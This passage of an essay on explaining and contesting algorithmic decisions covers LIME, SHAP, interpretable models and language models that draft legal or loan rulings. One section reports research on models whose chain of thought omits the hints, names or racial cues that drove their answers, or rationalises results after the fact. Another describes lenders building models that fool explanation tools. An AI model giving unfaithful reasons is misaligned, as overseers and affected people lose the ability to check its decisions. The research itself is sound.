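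Counterfactuals are easy to produce and easy for people to follow. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* cites research suggesting that children learn to reason this way sometime between the ages of five and twelve. But a single counterfactual shows only some of what the outcome depends on. When Wachter and her co-authors tested a small neural network that predicted law students' grades, some counterfactuals for Black students changed their race, which is good evidence that race affected the prediction. Race could still have affected the prediction where a counterfactual left it unchanged.

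### What the answers leave out

| Method | Steady job | Long residence |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, closest copies only | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| LIME, all four applications equally | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| SHAP, reference person with both | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| SHAP, reference person with only the job | −0.10 | 0 |
| Counterfactual search | Needs to change | Needs to change |

(LIME's figures are for having the advantage, SHAP's for lacking it.)

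Every line of this table is true of the lender's model once the settings are clear, but most could still mislead Tomas. Finding a job would raise his score only from 0.30 to 0.40, and he would be refused again, yet the job's share of −0.25 suggests that it would take him at least halfway to 0.80. This lender lends only to people with a long residence, yet the zero for residence suggests that his recent move did no harm. The counterfactual is the best guide to the decision, but it does not show that either change alone would raise his score slightly.

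None of these answers explains why the lender was right to refuse him. Perhaps settled borrowers are easier to reach when they fall behind. Perhaps the lender's records included very few people who had moved recently, and most of them had bad luck. Or short residence may mainly identify recent immigrants. The four scores could be the same in each case, so a program that works only from the scores cannot tell which is true. To find out, someone has to look at the records, the borrowers and the lender's purposes.

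### Methods that disagree

Data scientists often get conflicting explanations of the same prediction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who used explanation programs at technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee described a refused loan for which one program counted a bankruptcy towards the refusal and another counted it in the applicant's favour.

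The researchers then compared six methods on records of criminal defendants and German loan applicants, on news articles and on photographs. The six were LIME, a version of SHAP and four methods that measure how a neural network's output responds to tiny changes in its input. For a neural network trained on the defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in partly opposite orders. For news articles, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the most important words in the same position. LIME and SHAP did agree closely on photographs divided into large patches. For the defendants and the loan applicants, the methods disagreed at least as much on neural networks as on a simple formula of the kind Nora's bank used.

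In a follow-up survey, about two dozen people who work in the field saw pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86 per cent of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to settle the conflict.

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. SHAP gave two different answers about Tomas's residence, and both were correct because they answered different questions. But a lender with several correct answers can choose the least embarrassing one. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. That would give the lender fewer answers to choose from, although two methods can agree and still both omit what the applicant needs to know.

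### Answers that change when the bank retrains

A lender that uses the same method and the same reference people can still get different explanations from different versions of its model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes a credit model that uses annual income and the ratio of debt to income, which are correlated. A lender trains the model 20 times on the same data, changing only the random numbers used in training. SHAP can rank income as the main factor in about half of the versions and the debt ratio in the other half.

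A computer-checked proof shows that no method can rank a model's features in a way that is faithful, stable and complete when two features carry almost the same information. Training may produce a model that relies mostly on one of them or an equally good model that relies mostly on the other. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change when the model does, so a ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of them. Calling the two features a tie is the only way to avoid this, but it leaves the ranking incomplete. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of the 77 public datasets they examined.

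One proposed remedy is to train at least 25 models and average their explanations, so that fewer than one ranking in a hundred flips. Interchangeable features then come out roughly equal. This is a good way to learn what the data support. It is less suitable for a refusal letter, because the average may not describe the one model that refused the applicant, and European law requires the organisation to explain the procedure it "actually applied". A lender could avoid this problem by also using all 25 models to make the decision.

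The instability is also relevant to Lazar's concern that some people lose out only because of an arbitrary choice between equally accurate models. An applicant given a perfectly faithful explanation of the version that refused her would not learn that another version would have approved her.

### Two models with the same attribution

Many people use SHAP to work out what would happen if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, without further knowledge of the model, SHAP may be no better than guessing for this purpose. The result covers every method that, like SHAP, has two properties. The shares the method assigns to features must add up to the difference between the person's score and the average reference score, and if a model adds up separate effects, each feature's share must depend only on that feature's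 effect.

Suppose two lenders score people on income alone. An applicant who earns 40,000 scores 0.30 with each of them, and the reference group averages 0.50. The shares must add up to the difference between her score and that average, so income gets −0.20 at both lenders. At one, a slightly higher income would raise her score. At the other, the score falls between 40,000 and 45,000 before rising, so a small pay rise would lower it. She cannot tell from the −0.20 whether earning slightly more would help or hurt her.

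The theorem extends this to models with many features. For almost any way a model might behave near the applicant, and any share, some model has both. The proof requires models flexible enough to change their output for some inputs without changing it for others, as most neural networks can. It does not cover Tomas's model, where the lender can try all four applications.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because the theorem shows that the problem can arise but not how often it does. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of ordinary records (including one on credit approval) and three of images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they checked whether an explanation could predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was especially sensitive to that feature. SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment.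 LIME and other methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case being explained sometimes did much better on the ordinary records, but not on the images.

One recommended approach is to decide exactly what one wants to know about the model and then run it until one has the answer. In one example, checking whether any of ten features affects the output takes roughly 20,000 runs to catch more than 90 per cent of real effects. A bank could do that with its own model at little expense. Choosing the right question is harder, and a refused applicant may want to ask a different one from the bank.

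### Explanations arranged to mislead

A lender that wants to hide how its model decides can fool LIME and SHAP. Both methods rely on artificial variations of real cases, and a dishonest lender can build a model that treats these differently from genuine applications. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that decided purely by race or sex and disguised them in this way. The disguised models still discriminated on genuine cases, while LIME ranked a harmless feature first in at least 91 per cent of tests on each of three datasets. SHAP was somewhat harder to fool, but the disguise still moved race or sex out of first place in about two-thirds of cases or more.

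Counterfactuals are vulnerable too. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), by Slack and most of the same co-authors, describes models trained so that men and women seemed to need equally large changes to get a better decision. After a tiny alteration to the men's records, in one example half a year of age, the search for counterfactuals found far easier changes for them. The favoured group's changes could be up to 20 times smaller, and the models lost no accuracy. Simpler models and some randomness in the search made the manipulation harder. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence for LIME and SHAP.

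These experiments show what a lender determined to cheat could do, but they are not evidence that lenders are doing it. They matter because the institution that owes the explanation usually also produces it. However, an inspector can more simply compare a model's decisions across racial groups. This will expose a model as crude as the ones in these experiments, whatever its explanations look like, because its discrimination has to show up in decisions about real people.

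### Too complex, or clear but strange

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, a 2018 article by the legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, distinguishes two complaints about models that people often confuse. The first is that a model is inscrutable, meaning too complex for anyone to follow. The second is that it is nonintuitive, meaning that people can follow the rule but cannot see why it should hold.

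A model that combines five thousand sensible facts about a borrower's payments is inscrutable, because people can't follow how it combines them. A simple rule can still be nonintuitive if people can't see why it would predict risk, such as one that adds ten points of risk for scrolling quickly through the application form. Simplifying a model makes it less inscrutable but may not make it more intuitive. Similarly, LIME and SHAP can help people see that a model used scrolling speed, but they don't explain why scrolling speed would be related to risk.

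Selbst and Barocas think people usually judge a model by comparing an explanation of it with their own sense of what should matter. This works for obvious faults, such as when LIME shows that asking for a larger loan improves an applicant's chances. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, point out that such a conflict shows only that the model goes wrong somewhere near the applicant's case, which is not enough to overturn the decision to refuse her.

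Intuition is also unreliable for judging patterns that are real but unexpected, and finding those is one of the main reasons for using machine learning. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to record how and why they built a model, including what they chose to predict, which data they left out, and what they tested. Tomas's lender would need such records to find out why residence matters so much in its model.

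### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks institutions should use readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that an explanation of an opaque model has to be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model everywhere, the institution could use the explanation instead.

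An imitation of a model can rely on different features from the original. Rudin's example is an analysis of COMPAS, the risk score in the Loomis case, by the news organisation ProPublica. ProPublica fitted a simple formula to the scores, found that race mattered in the formula, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race, and may use them in a way that a simple formula cannot reproduce. COMPAS could still be unfair, since a score can treat one group unfairly without using race as an input. But a defendant who was told "the model rated you as high risk because you are Black" might have been told something false about the model.

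Rudin also points to a model with three rules, based on age and past crimes, that predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS. A defendant can check those rules against his own record in a minute. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, and if clerks mistype one in a hundred, more than half of all defendants will have at least one error in their file.

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models have to be less accurate, at least for structured data, meaning tables of meaningful facts like those in a loan file. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the competing methods differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Reading the results led her team to correct mistakes in the data, which improved the predictions much more. She has never come across a high-stakes problem that needed a black box. She adds that companies have more to gain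 from opacity, because they cannot easily charge for each use of three rules that fit on a card.

### What readability costs now

The best evidence on whether interpretable models lose accuracy concerns the explainable boosting machine (EBM). An EBM has a separate curve for each feature and some small tables for pairs of features. A person's score is the sum of the values read from these curves and tables. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes EBMs as competitive with leading black-box models on standard datasets about income and heart disease.

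*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared models on 24 real datasets by how often each gave a randomly chosen positive case, such as a borrower who defaulted, a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The figure for the explainable boosting machine (EBM) was 90.8 per cent, within a hundredth of a percentage point of the figure for XGBoost, a popular program that combines many decision trees. The figure for LightGBM, another such program, was about a tenth of a point higher.

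This seems to confirm Rudin's view, except that the average EBM had 2,278 components. A bank could still show an applicant the handful of exact values that made up her score, but hardly anyone could read the whole model. Models with about 100 components were 0.6 to 1.4 points behind the leaders when the comparison also included 16 artificial datasets.

EBMs do worse in other tests. *TabArena* (2025) ranks models with the Elo system from chess. The best EBM had a rating of 1292 and the leading model, a neural network, had 1569, which means the leader should win about five comparisons in six. Opaque models have improved since then. In a later ranking in *TabPFN-3* (2026), the strongest version of that system, a neural network already trained on other tables, should beat the 2025 leader about four times in five.

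Elo ratings show how often a model wins but not by how much, and the margins can be small. *Light-Weight Benchmarks Reveal the Hidden Hardware Cost of Zero-Shot Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) tested earlier models of the same kind on four datasets. They usually gained less than one percentage point over well-tuned decision trees, and one of them cost about 2,100 times as much to run as XGBoost.

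How much accuracy a readable model gives up also depends on the data. *TabBioMed* (2026) includes five biological datasets with a few hundred samples and more than 13,000 features each. On these, the lasso, an old method that adds up weighted features and sets many of the weights to zero, still performed well for the computing time it needed. Opaque models have a much larger advantage in images and sound, where individual inputs such as pixels mean nothing on their own. Rudin accepts this for vision, though she thinks researchers can make those models somewhat readable too.

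For the kind of records a lender or a court keeps, using a model that people can read often lowers accuracy by around a percentage point. For a lender with 10,000 applicants, one point means 100 more mistakes. But benchmarks don't count the mistakes that people find only because they can read a model, like the ones in the New York grid data. Lenders seem to think the loss of accuracy is often worth accepting, since Górski reports that many of them prefer simple algorithms that their staff can work with.

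Rudin has proposed that nobody be allowed to use a black box for a high-stakes decision without proving that no readable model is about as accurate. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), this rule would probably exclude black boxes from nearly all such decisions. Later evidence makes that less certain. Much would depend on whether a regulator counted a gap of one point as "about as accurate" and a model with 2,278 components as readable.

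### Whether a readable rule is a reason

Tomas's lender uses a model that is very easy to read, so the lender can tell him that it lends only to people with both a steady job and a long residence. This statement is true of every applicant, and Tomas can hold the lender to it if a neighbour without a job gets a loan, so it is much more useful to him than a list of attributions.

If Tomas asks why his residence matters, the lender can reply that borrowers with both advantages repaid far more often. That is evidence about him, and perhaps a weak reason. Whether it is a good one depends on why those borrowers repaid more often, and the rule would be the same whatever the explanation. If settled borrowers are easier to contact when a payment is late, the lender has a reason it can defend. But if banks used to refuse newcomers cheap loans, and newcomers defaulted more often because they took expensive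 ones, the lender would be penalizing Tomas for the banks' past refusals. Rudin makes a related point when she warns that explaining how a model works is different from explaining how the world works.

The three rules for predicting arrests raise a harder problem. Young people are more likely to be arrested again, so the rules count youth as a risk. Judges often treat youth as grounds for a lighter sentence, because a nineteen-year-old has had less time to learn better. Both uses of age make sense, and the judge has to decide which matters in each case. Even a perfectly accurate prediction of arrest would not settle that. But if the rules are short enough to read, she can at least see that they already count a defendant's age against him.

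A judge who has the three rules in front of her will also notice that they leave out the current crime, and can decide for herself how much weight to give it. COMPAS does not take into account how serious that crime is either, but Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

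## Reasons written by language models

A scoring model produces only a number, so a person or another program has to supply the reasons. A language model, a neural network trained to continue text, can produce the decision and the reasons together. If Nora's bank gives a language model her file and the bank's lending policy, the model can write a refusal with several paragraphs of argument about her debts. That looks much closer to what a refused applicant wants than a list of feature weights. Its value to her depends on how good the argument is and whether it played any part in the refusal.

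### How well they argue

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The appeal had four versions. The defendant was either a remorseful man who later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who ridiculed the tribunal, and the precedent supported either upholding or overturning his conviction. Only the precedent was legally relevant. The judges were more likely to side with the sympathetic defendant and gave the precedent less weight than the law required. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, as law students had done. Most of the other language models tested did the same.

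The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that in a later test, human judges deciding which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors. Posner and Saran do not conclude that the model is the better judge. Legal scholars have argued for centuries about whether a judge who bends a rule for a deserving defendant is doing the job badly or well.

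The war crimes experiment also provides some evidence about the reasons GPT-4o gives. Changing the defendant's character did not change the model's decisions, so an opinion that left out his character did not omit a factor in the decision. The same omission in a human judge's opinion might have been misleading.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes how language models attempted the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. With software that retrieved relevant legal texts, GPT-4.1 reached 88.4 per cent accuracy in controlled tests. A non-expert might have thought a professional had drafted its written rulings, but the judges on the committee found "cardinal errors" in them. Across all the models, factual correctness averaged 72 per cent, and the accuracy of the legal reasoning was below 40 per cent.

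*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, on recent free-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. In such cases the Court asks whether the state interfered with someone's expression, whether a law allowed it, whether the aim was legitimate, and whether the interference was necessary in a democratic society. GPT-5.4 covered nearly all of these steps even when not told to. Three law students compared its treatment of each step with the Court's and gave it average marks between 3.95 and 4.45 out of 5, depending on the wording of the task.

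The model correctly predicted the Court's ruling in 77 to 82 per cent of 22 cases. The Court had found a violation in 77 per cent of them, so always guessing "violation" would have done about as well. The quality of the model's reasoning was almost unrelated to whether its prediction was right. The reasoning received an average mark of 4.27 when the prediction was correct and 4.20 when it was wrong.

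One of the cases concerned printouts and photocopies sent to a Turkish prisoner. The Court accepted that staff could not reasonably check large amounts of loose paper for hidden messages. GPT-5.4's answer did not account for this practical difficulty. GPT-5.4 also wrote that the facts "strongly" supported finding the interference unlawful, but did not make that finding.

These were small studies, and OpenAI has released stronger models since, so the errors may already be rarer. People will still need to check for them. When Raina and colleagues had three other language models mark the same texts, the models' marks agreed with one another more than the students' marks did, but the two sets matched only weakly. An agency that used one model to write its reasons and another to approve them could mistake agreement between the models for evidence that the reasons were good.

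### Who uses them

Over 60 per cent of judges in one survey had used AI in their work, according to a Washington Post report that Althouse (2026) quotes on her blog. She wonders what counted as "using" it. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, told the Post that he uses it to produce chronologies that would take his clerks up to an hour. Other courts go further. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) describes a Dutch pilot in which language models help judges write criminal verdicts, and a Brazilian system, INACIA, that classifies cases by whether they are grounded in law and gives reasons for each.

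Under the Quebec courts' 2026 guidelines, judges may use generative AI for some supporting tasks but not to replace judicial reasoning, the assessment of evidence or deliberation (Saint-Arnaud, 2026, *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning*). American judges have less guidance. Lawfare describes their current options as avoiding the most advanced models, trying them through personal accounts, or relying on whatever their legal research service includes.

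Quebec's line is hard to apply to drafting, because writing an opinion is partly a way of deliberating. A judge who writes her own opinion may find that she can't defend her hunch. If she asks a language model to write it, she will probably get a fluent opinion whichever side she picked, so she loses that warning.

Agencies and arbitrators have also begun to use language models to draft decisions. In 2024 Gizmodo reported that Nevada planned to use a Google model to draft rulings from the transcripts of unemployment benefit appeal hearings. A human referee would review the drafts. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided without oral hearings. A human arbitrator reviews each draft award.

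A Canadian court has set aside an arbitrator's award for relying too heavily on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* calls the decision apparently novel and raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance in an award with no obvious mistakes. So far, invented citations have usually revealed it.

### Judgments that could not be found

In October 2025 a customs official in Surat, India, imposed a penalty of about 4.25 billion rupees on Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya for declaring natural diamonds as laboratory-grown. The High Court of Gujarat dismissed his appeal. When he told the Supreme Court that AI had generated some of the official's citations, the judges looked them up. Justice Datta (2026) records in *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya vs Union Of India* that some of the cases did not exist or had fake citations, and that some real ones did not support the conclusions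 the official drew from them. On 2 September 2026 the Court cancelled the penalty and sent the case to a different officer of the same rank.

The judges relied on a rule the Court had set two months earlier. IANS's *SC Zero Tolerance for AI-Generated Fake Judgments* (2026) reports that earlier case, in which a company tribunal had cited invented precedents in insolvency proceedings. The Court held that a ruling based on such material is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not the material affected the result. It did not rule out the proper use of AI.

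The next dispute, in the Bombay High Court, concerned an order that the Commissioner of Customs in Mumbai made against Quanta Logistics on 11 August 2026. The company argued that the Commissioner had resorted to AI without thinking independently, and that two Supreme Court judgments cited in the order did not appear in any database. Joshi (2026) reports in *Bombay High Court quashes Customs order flagged for citing non-existent AI-generated judgments* that the department did not supply copies of the judgments when the company asked for them. The department then agreed that the court could quash the order and have the matter considered again, and the court did so on 30 October.

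Because the department agreed, nobody had to prove how the Commissioner had written the order. In Contestability's *A reason anyone can check is easy to contest* (2026), Kerry Thornhill points out that the High Court's ruling does not record that the judges checked the citations or that the department admitted using AI. The case therefore shows how a party can challenge a suspicious reason, but it does not establish that a language model decided anything.

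Thornhill's main point is that Quanta could check the citations without inside access to the department, because Supreme Court judgments are public. If the Commissioner had relied on an unexplained risk score, the company would have had nothing to look up. The company's check would also fail to detect a more careful official who had a language model cite only real and relevant judgments, even if none of them had influenced the penalty.

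### Hints the reasoning leaves out

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text so far. If the model states its decision before its reasons, the written reasons cannot have produced the decision. Many newer models therefore write a "chain of thought" before they answer. That text can influence the answer, but the model may also reach its answer through computation that the text doesn't describe.

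People outside the company that develops a model may not see its chain of thought. In the European Court study, GPT-5.4's reasoning averaged 1,700 to 3,550 tokens per case, longer than the final assessment, and OpenAI does not release it. For one of the three versions of the task, even the summary of that reasoning was empty half the time. A party to a case would normally see only the final text.

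Researchers test faithfulness by adding something to a question that shouldn't affect the answer. When the answer changes, they check whether the reasoning mentions the addition. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) established the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with a nudge towards one answer, such as a user's guess or a set of worked examples in which the right answer was always A. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. They reviewed 426 explanations that supported the nudged answer, and only one mentioned the nudge.

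Another of their tests is more like an official's decision. The models read about an ambiguous incident involving two people of different races, with a weak piece of evidence against each, and had to say which of them had done something wrong. The researchers then swapped the evidence between the two people. A model that was deciding on the evidence should have changed its answer, but the models sometimes blamed the same person both times and cited a different detail in support.

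In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) repeated the hint experiment on models trained to reason at length. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers, and looked at the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. In those cases, the reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek's R1. Rewarding correct answers in training raised Claude's rate at first, but it levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on a harder one.

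Claude's reasoning was also longer when it did not mention the hint, averaging about 2,060 tokens rather than 1,440. A long, careful-looking argument is therefore not evidence that the reasons it gives are the real ones.

Later experiments replace the artificial hints with information that an employer or lender would have on file. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had language models screen job candidates whose applications differed only in signs of race and sex, such as the name. When the instructions included realistic details about the company, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. A similar bias appeared when only a candidate's college hinted at race, and the models' chain of thought did not reveal it.

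In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for such influences in decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. Their program proposes factors that might matter, varies them, and keeps those that change a model's decisions without appearing in its reasoning. It found some factors that earlier researchers had identified by hand, such as sex and race, and others that few people would have suspected, including how formally an applicant wrote.

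METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported a more encouraging result. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) argues that the hints in Chen and colleagues' experiment were too easy, since a model can copy a professor's answer without any reasoning. When METR used hints that took several steps to work out, the models almost always wrote those steps down. This helps when a decision depends on complicated calculations, but a name on an application is an easy hint and can influence a model without any written steps.

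As models improve, they may also need to write down less of their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. An OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. If the trend continues, METR's result will apply to fewer tasks.

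### What the inside of a model can confirm

Some researchers examine a model's internal calculations and compare them with what it writes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using a substitute model that imitates the original but has parts that are easier to interpret. They traced how these parts influenced one another on a particular question. Then they suppressed some of the parts in the original and checked whether its output changed as expected.

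When asked to add 36 and 59, Claude followed two paths at once. One estimated the answer roughly, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had presumably learned to explain addition from text written by people, while training had given it a different way of adding.

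In another example, a user asked Claude for five times the cosine of a large number, rounded down, and mentioned having got 4. Claude could not really calculate the cosine, but it wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, as if it had worked this out, and then multiplied by five to reach 4. The researchers traced the 0.8 back to the user's answer, which Claude had in effect divided by five. Officials do much the same when they pick a result first and then find a fact to support it.

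The method has serious limits. Anthropic reported that it gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried and captured only a fraction of the model's calculations. Anthropic also reported that a person needed a few hours to interpret the results for a prompt of a few dozen words, whereas a benefits file can run to thousands.

Looking for one particular influence is easier. Karvonen and Marks located patterns in the models' internal activity that represented race and sex, and removed them while the models were screening candidates. The gap in interview rates usually fell below 1 percentage point and never exceeded 2.5, which is good evidence that those patterns had been causing it. But the researchers already knew what they were looking for. If they found that a model had represented Nora's debts while refusing her, they would have some reason to think the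 debts contributed to the refusal, but they would not know whether anything else did.

Models can sometimes describe their own decisions accurately. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to choose between options such as flats or loans using randomly chosen weights for their features. The model could then report those weights fairly well, and further training on such reports made them more accurate. People choosing between homes in a table can also report how they weigh the features. In both cases the relevant features are listed, so the result gives less assurance that a model can report an influence that nobody listed.

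### A refusal that turned on a name

Suppose Nora's bank has a language model decide on her loan and write the letter. The model refuses the loan, and the reason given in the letter is that three job changes in two years make her income uncertain. The facts are right, the bank's policy allows refusals on that ground, and a lawyer would find nothing wrong with the argument. An employee then runs the file through the model 100 times under Nora's surname and 100 times under a different one, changing nothing else. The model refuses the loan 80 times under Nora's surname and 20 times under the other.

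Babic and colleagues think that people should judge models by whether good reasons support their decisions, and they could defend the letter on that basis. Claude gave a false account of how it added 36 and 59, but the schoolbook method it described still proves that the answer is 95, and nobody is worse off for relying on it. Anyone can likewise check a legal argument, whatever its writer was thinking. Human officials often misreport their own motives too. Metikoš and van Domselaar add that, on a cost-benefit view, courts might accept unfaithful explanations if the software saved enough time and money.

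The comparison with arithmetic works when the reasons leave only one possible answer. If the bank must refuse anyone whose repayments would exceed 40 per cent of income, and Nora's would take 55 per cent, a letter giving these reasons proves that the refusal was correct. Her name may still have influenced the model. If it did, the bank's mistake was to approve people with other names whom its policy required it to refuse. Nora can then complain that the bank treated her unequally, but not that it should have given her the loan.

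Job changes are different because the policy allows the bank to refuse her for them but does not require it to. The bank had a choice, and her name largely determined what it chose. A reviewer who reads the letter will find that the refusal was permissible, and will find the same for every other applicant with a similar name, so the discrimination will continue. Indian judges would cancel a decision over one invented precedent, even if it made no difference to the result, but checking citations would not reveal the discrimination behind this letter.

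Nora would also waste her appeal. Metikoš and van Domselaar warn that people who are not given a system's real reasoning may focus on factors that barely mattered. She might collect letters from her employers to show that each move was a promotion. The model would then receive the new evidence along with the same name, and could refuse her again, this time giving her low savings as the reason, much as the models in the 2023 experiment cited a different detail against the same suspect.

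Better legal reasoning would not solve this. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys proposals to have AI systems use methods of legal interpretation, some of which limit the sources a decision-maker may consult. A model trained to use these methods might write a letter about job changes that is even harder to fault, but the bank would still have to find out whether the name had affected the decision.

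The bank did find the problem by running the file under two names, a test that is easy to run and far more reliable than asking the model. A defender of the letter could therefore answer that the bank never needed the model to report its reasons faithfully. But a defender who answers this way abandons the claim that sound reasons open to review are enough, because the bank caught the problem without considering the reasons. The employee also had to suspect that the name mattered, and she would have been much less likely to test whether the formality of Nora's writing did.

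The better defence is to treat the letter as a draft. If a loan officer reads Nora's file without her name, independently decides that the job changes are too risky, and would have approved her without them, then they are the bank's real reason, and the letter is faithful to the officer's decision, which is the one that counts. Why the model first mentioned them no longer matters, just as it would not matter why a junior colleague had suggested the argument.

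The bank officer has to be able to disagree with the model's draft letter, and a fluent argument for refusal makes that harder. The bank could have the model write the best letter it can for each outcome and give him both. If the two are equally persuasive, neither helps him much in deciding, and he has to go back to the file. That takes time, and a bank that bought the software to save its officers' time will be tempted to show him only one letter and ask him to sign it.

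## What a person needs to challenge a decision

Someone who is refused can accept the decision and try to do better next time, or dispute it. Recourse is what they can change to get a better decision in future. Contestability is the ability to have a past decision reviewed or reversed because it was wrong. Research on explanation programs has concentrated on recourse, but even sound advice on how to get a better result may not reveal that the original decision was mistaken.

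A lender refused Tomas a loan because his score was 0.30 and he needed 0.50. Suppose the lender's model also uses a third fact, whether an applicant has defaulted before, and Tomas's file mistakenly records a default by another man with the same name. If the lender corrected the file, Tomas's score would rise to 0.60 and he would get the loan.

The lender does not know about the mistake, so it advises him to find steady work and stay longer at one address. The advice is accurate, since he would score 0.80 if he did both, even with the default on file. But he could spend three years following it to get a loan he should have had at once. He would still not know that the other man's default was on his file, and in the meantime it might stop him from getting a flat or a phone contract.

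### Advice for next time

A person who asks for recourse accepts that the refusal was correct. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore expect good recourse advice to change the lender's decision and also improve the applicant's chances of repaying. Finding steady work would probably do both, but an applicant who registers at his parents' address, where he lived for years, may raise his score without becoming more likely to repay.

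A counterfactual explanation tells Tomas which facts would have to be different for the decision to change, but not how to change them. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Alice Huang and Thomas Grote note that such explanations often ignore how one feature affects another. For example, Tomas may find steady work only in another town, and moving there would set his length of residence back to zero.

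Advice can also stop being true because people follow it, as König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) point out in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*. Suppose a long residence at one address predicts repayment because settled people tend to be careful with money. If thousands of less careful applicants stay at one address only because the lender told them to, a long residence will predict repayment less well, and the model will give it less weight when the lender refits the model. Tomas could do everything the lender asked, reapply after three years and be refused again.

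### What makes a refusal wrong

To dispute a decision, a person needs some standard by which it was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues take theirs from the decision-maker's own aims. They distinguish three decisions about the same applicant:

- The decision that is correct about the facts: approve if y = 1.
- The decision that is correct given the features: approve if p(x) > τ.
- The actual decision: approve if p̂(x̃) > τ.

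Here y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not, x is the applicant's true features, p(x) is the real probability that someone with those features repays, and τ is the threshold the lender chose. The lender doesn't know p and cannot be sure of x, so it uses its model's estimate, p̂, and the features on file, x̃.

Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision that matches the facts "normatively correct" and one that matches the true features "epistemically correct". "Normatively" here refers only to the lender's aim of lending to people who repay, whether or not that aim is good.

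Suppose 100 applicants share the same features and 30 of them would repay. A lender with a threshold of 0.50 refuses all 100, which is correct given their features but wrong about the 30 who would repay. The lender accepted such mistakes when it set the threshold, but not the mistake about Tomas. If the model is right that 60 per cent of people with his true features repay, the lender's own policy was to approve him.

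Holding lenders to their own standards is practical because most disputes never reach a court. A lender that wants borrowers who repay has a reason to listen to an applicant who can show that he will repay.

But people may also object to the standard itself. A student might argue that using AI in an exam should not count as cheating, and Nora might argue that nobody should judge a borrower by how fast she scrolls. Freiesleben and colleagues set such objections aside. Kolářová and Schmude argue that people need to know a system's purpose and the values behind it to decide whether to contest a decision and through which channel. Their example is a program that Austria's employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' employability but never put into operation. A jobseeker who knew only how the program weighed her details could have looked for a mistake in her rating. She would also have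 needed to know that the agency planned to allot support by predicted employability before she could question whether it should.

### An error somewhere nearby

Freiesleben and colleagues rank complaints by how strongly each one supports reversing a decision. This table lists the strongest first.

| Level | What is wrong | What could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively contestable | The decision is mistaken about whether the applicant would repay | Important facts that the model left out |
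| Epistemically contestable | The applicant's true features call for the opposite decision | Wrong data, or equally good models that disagree |
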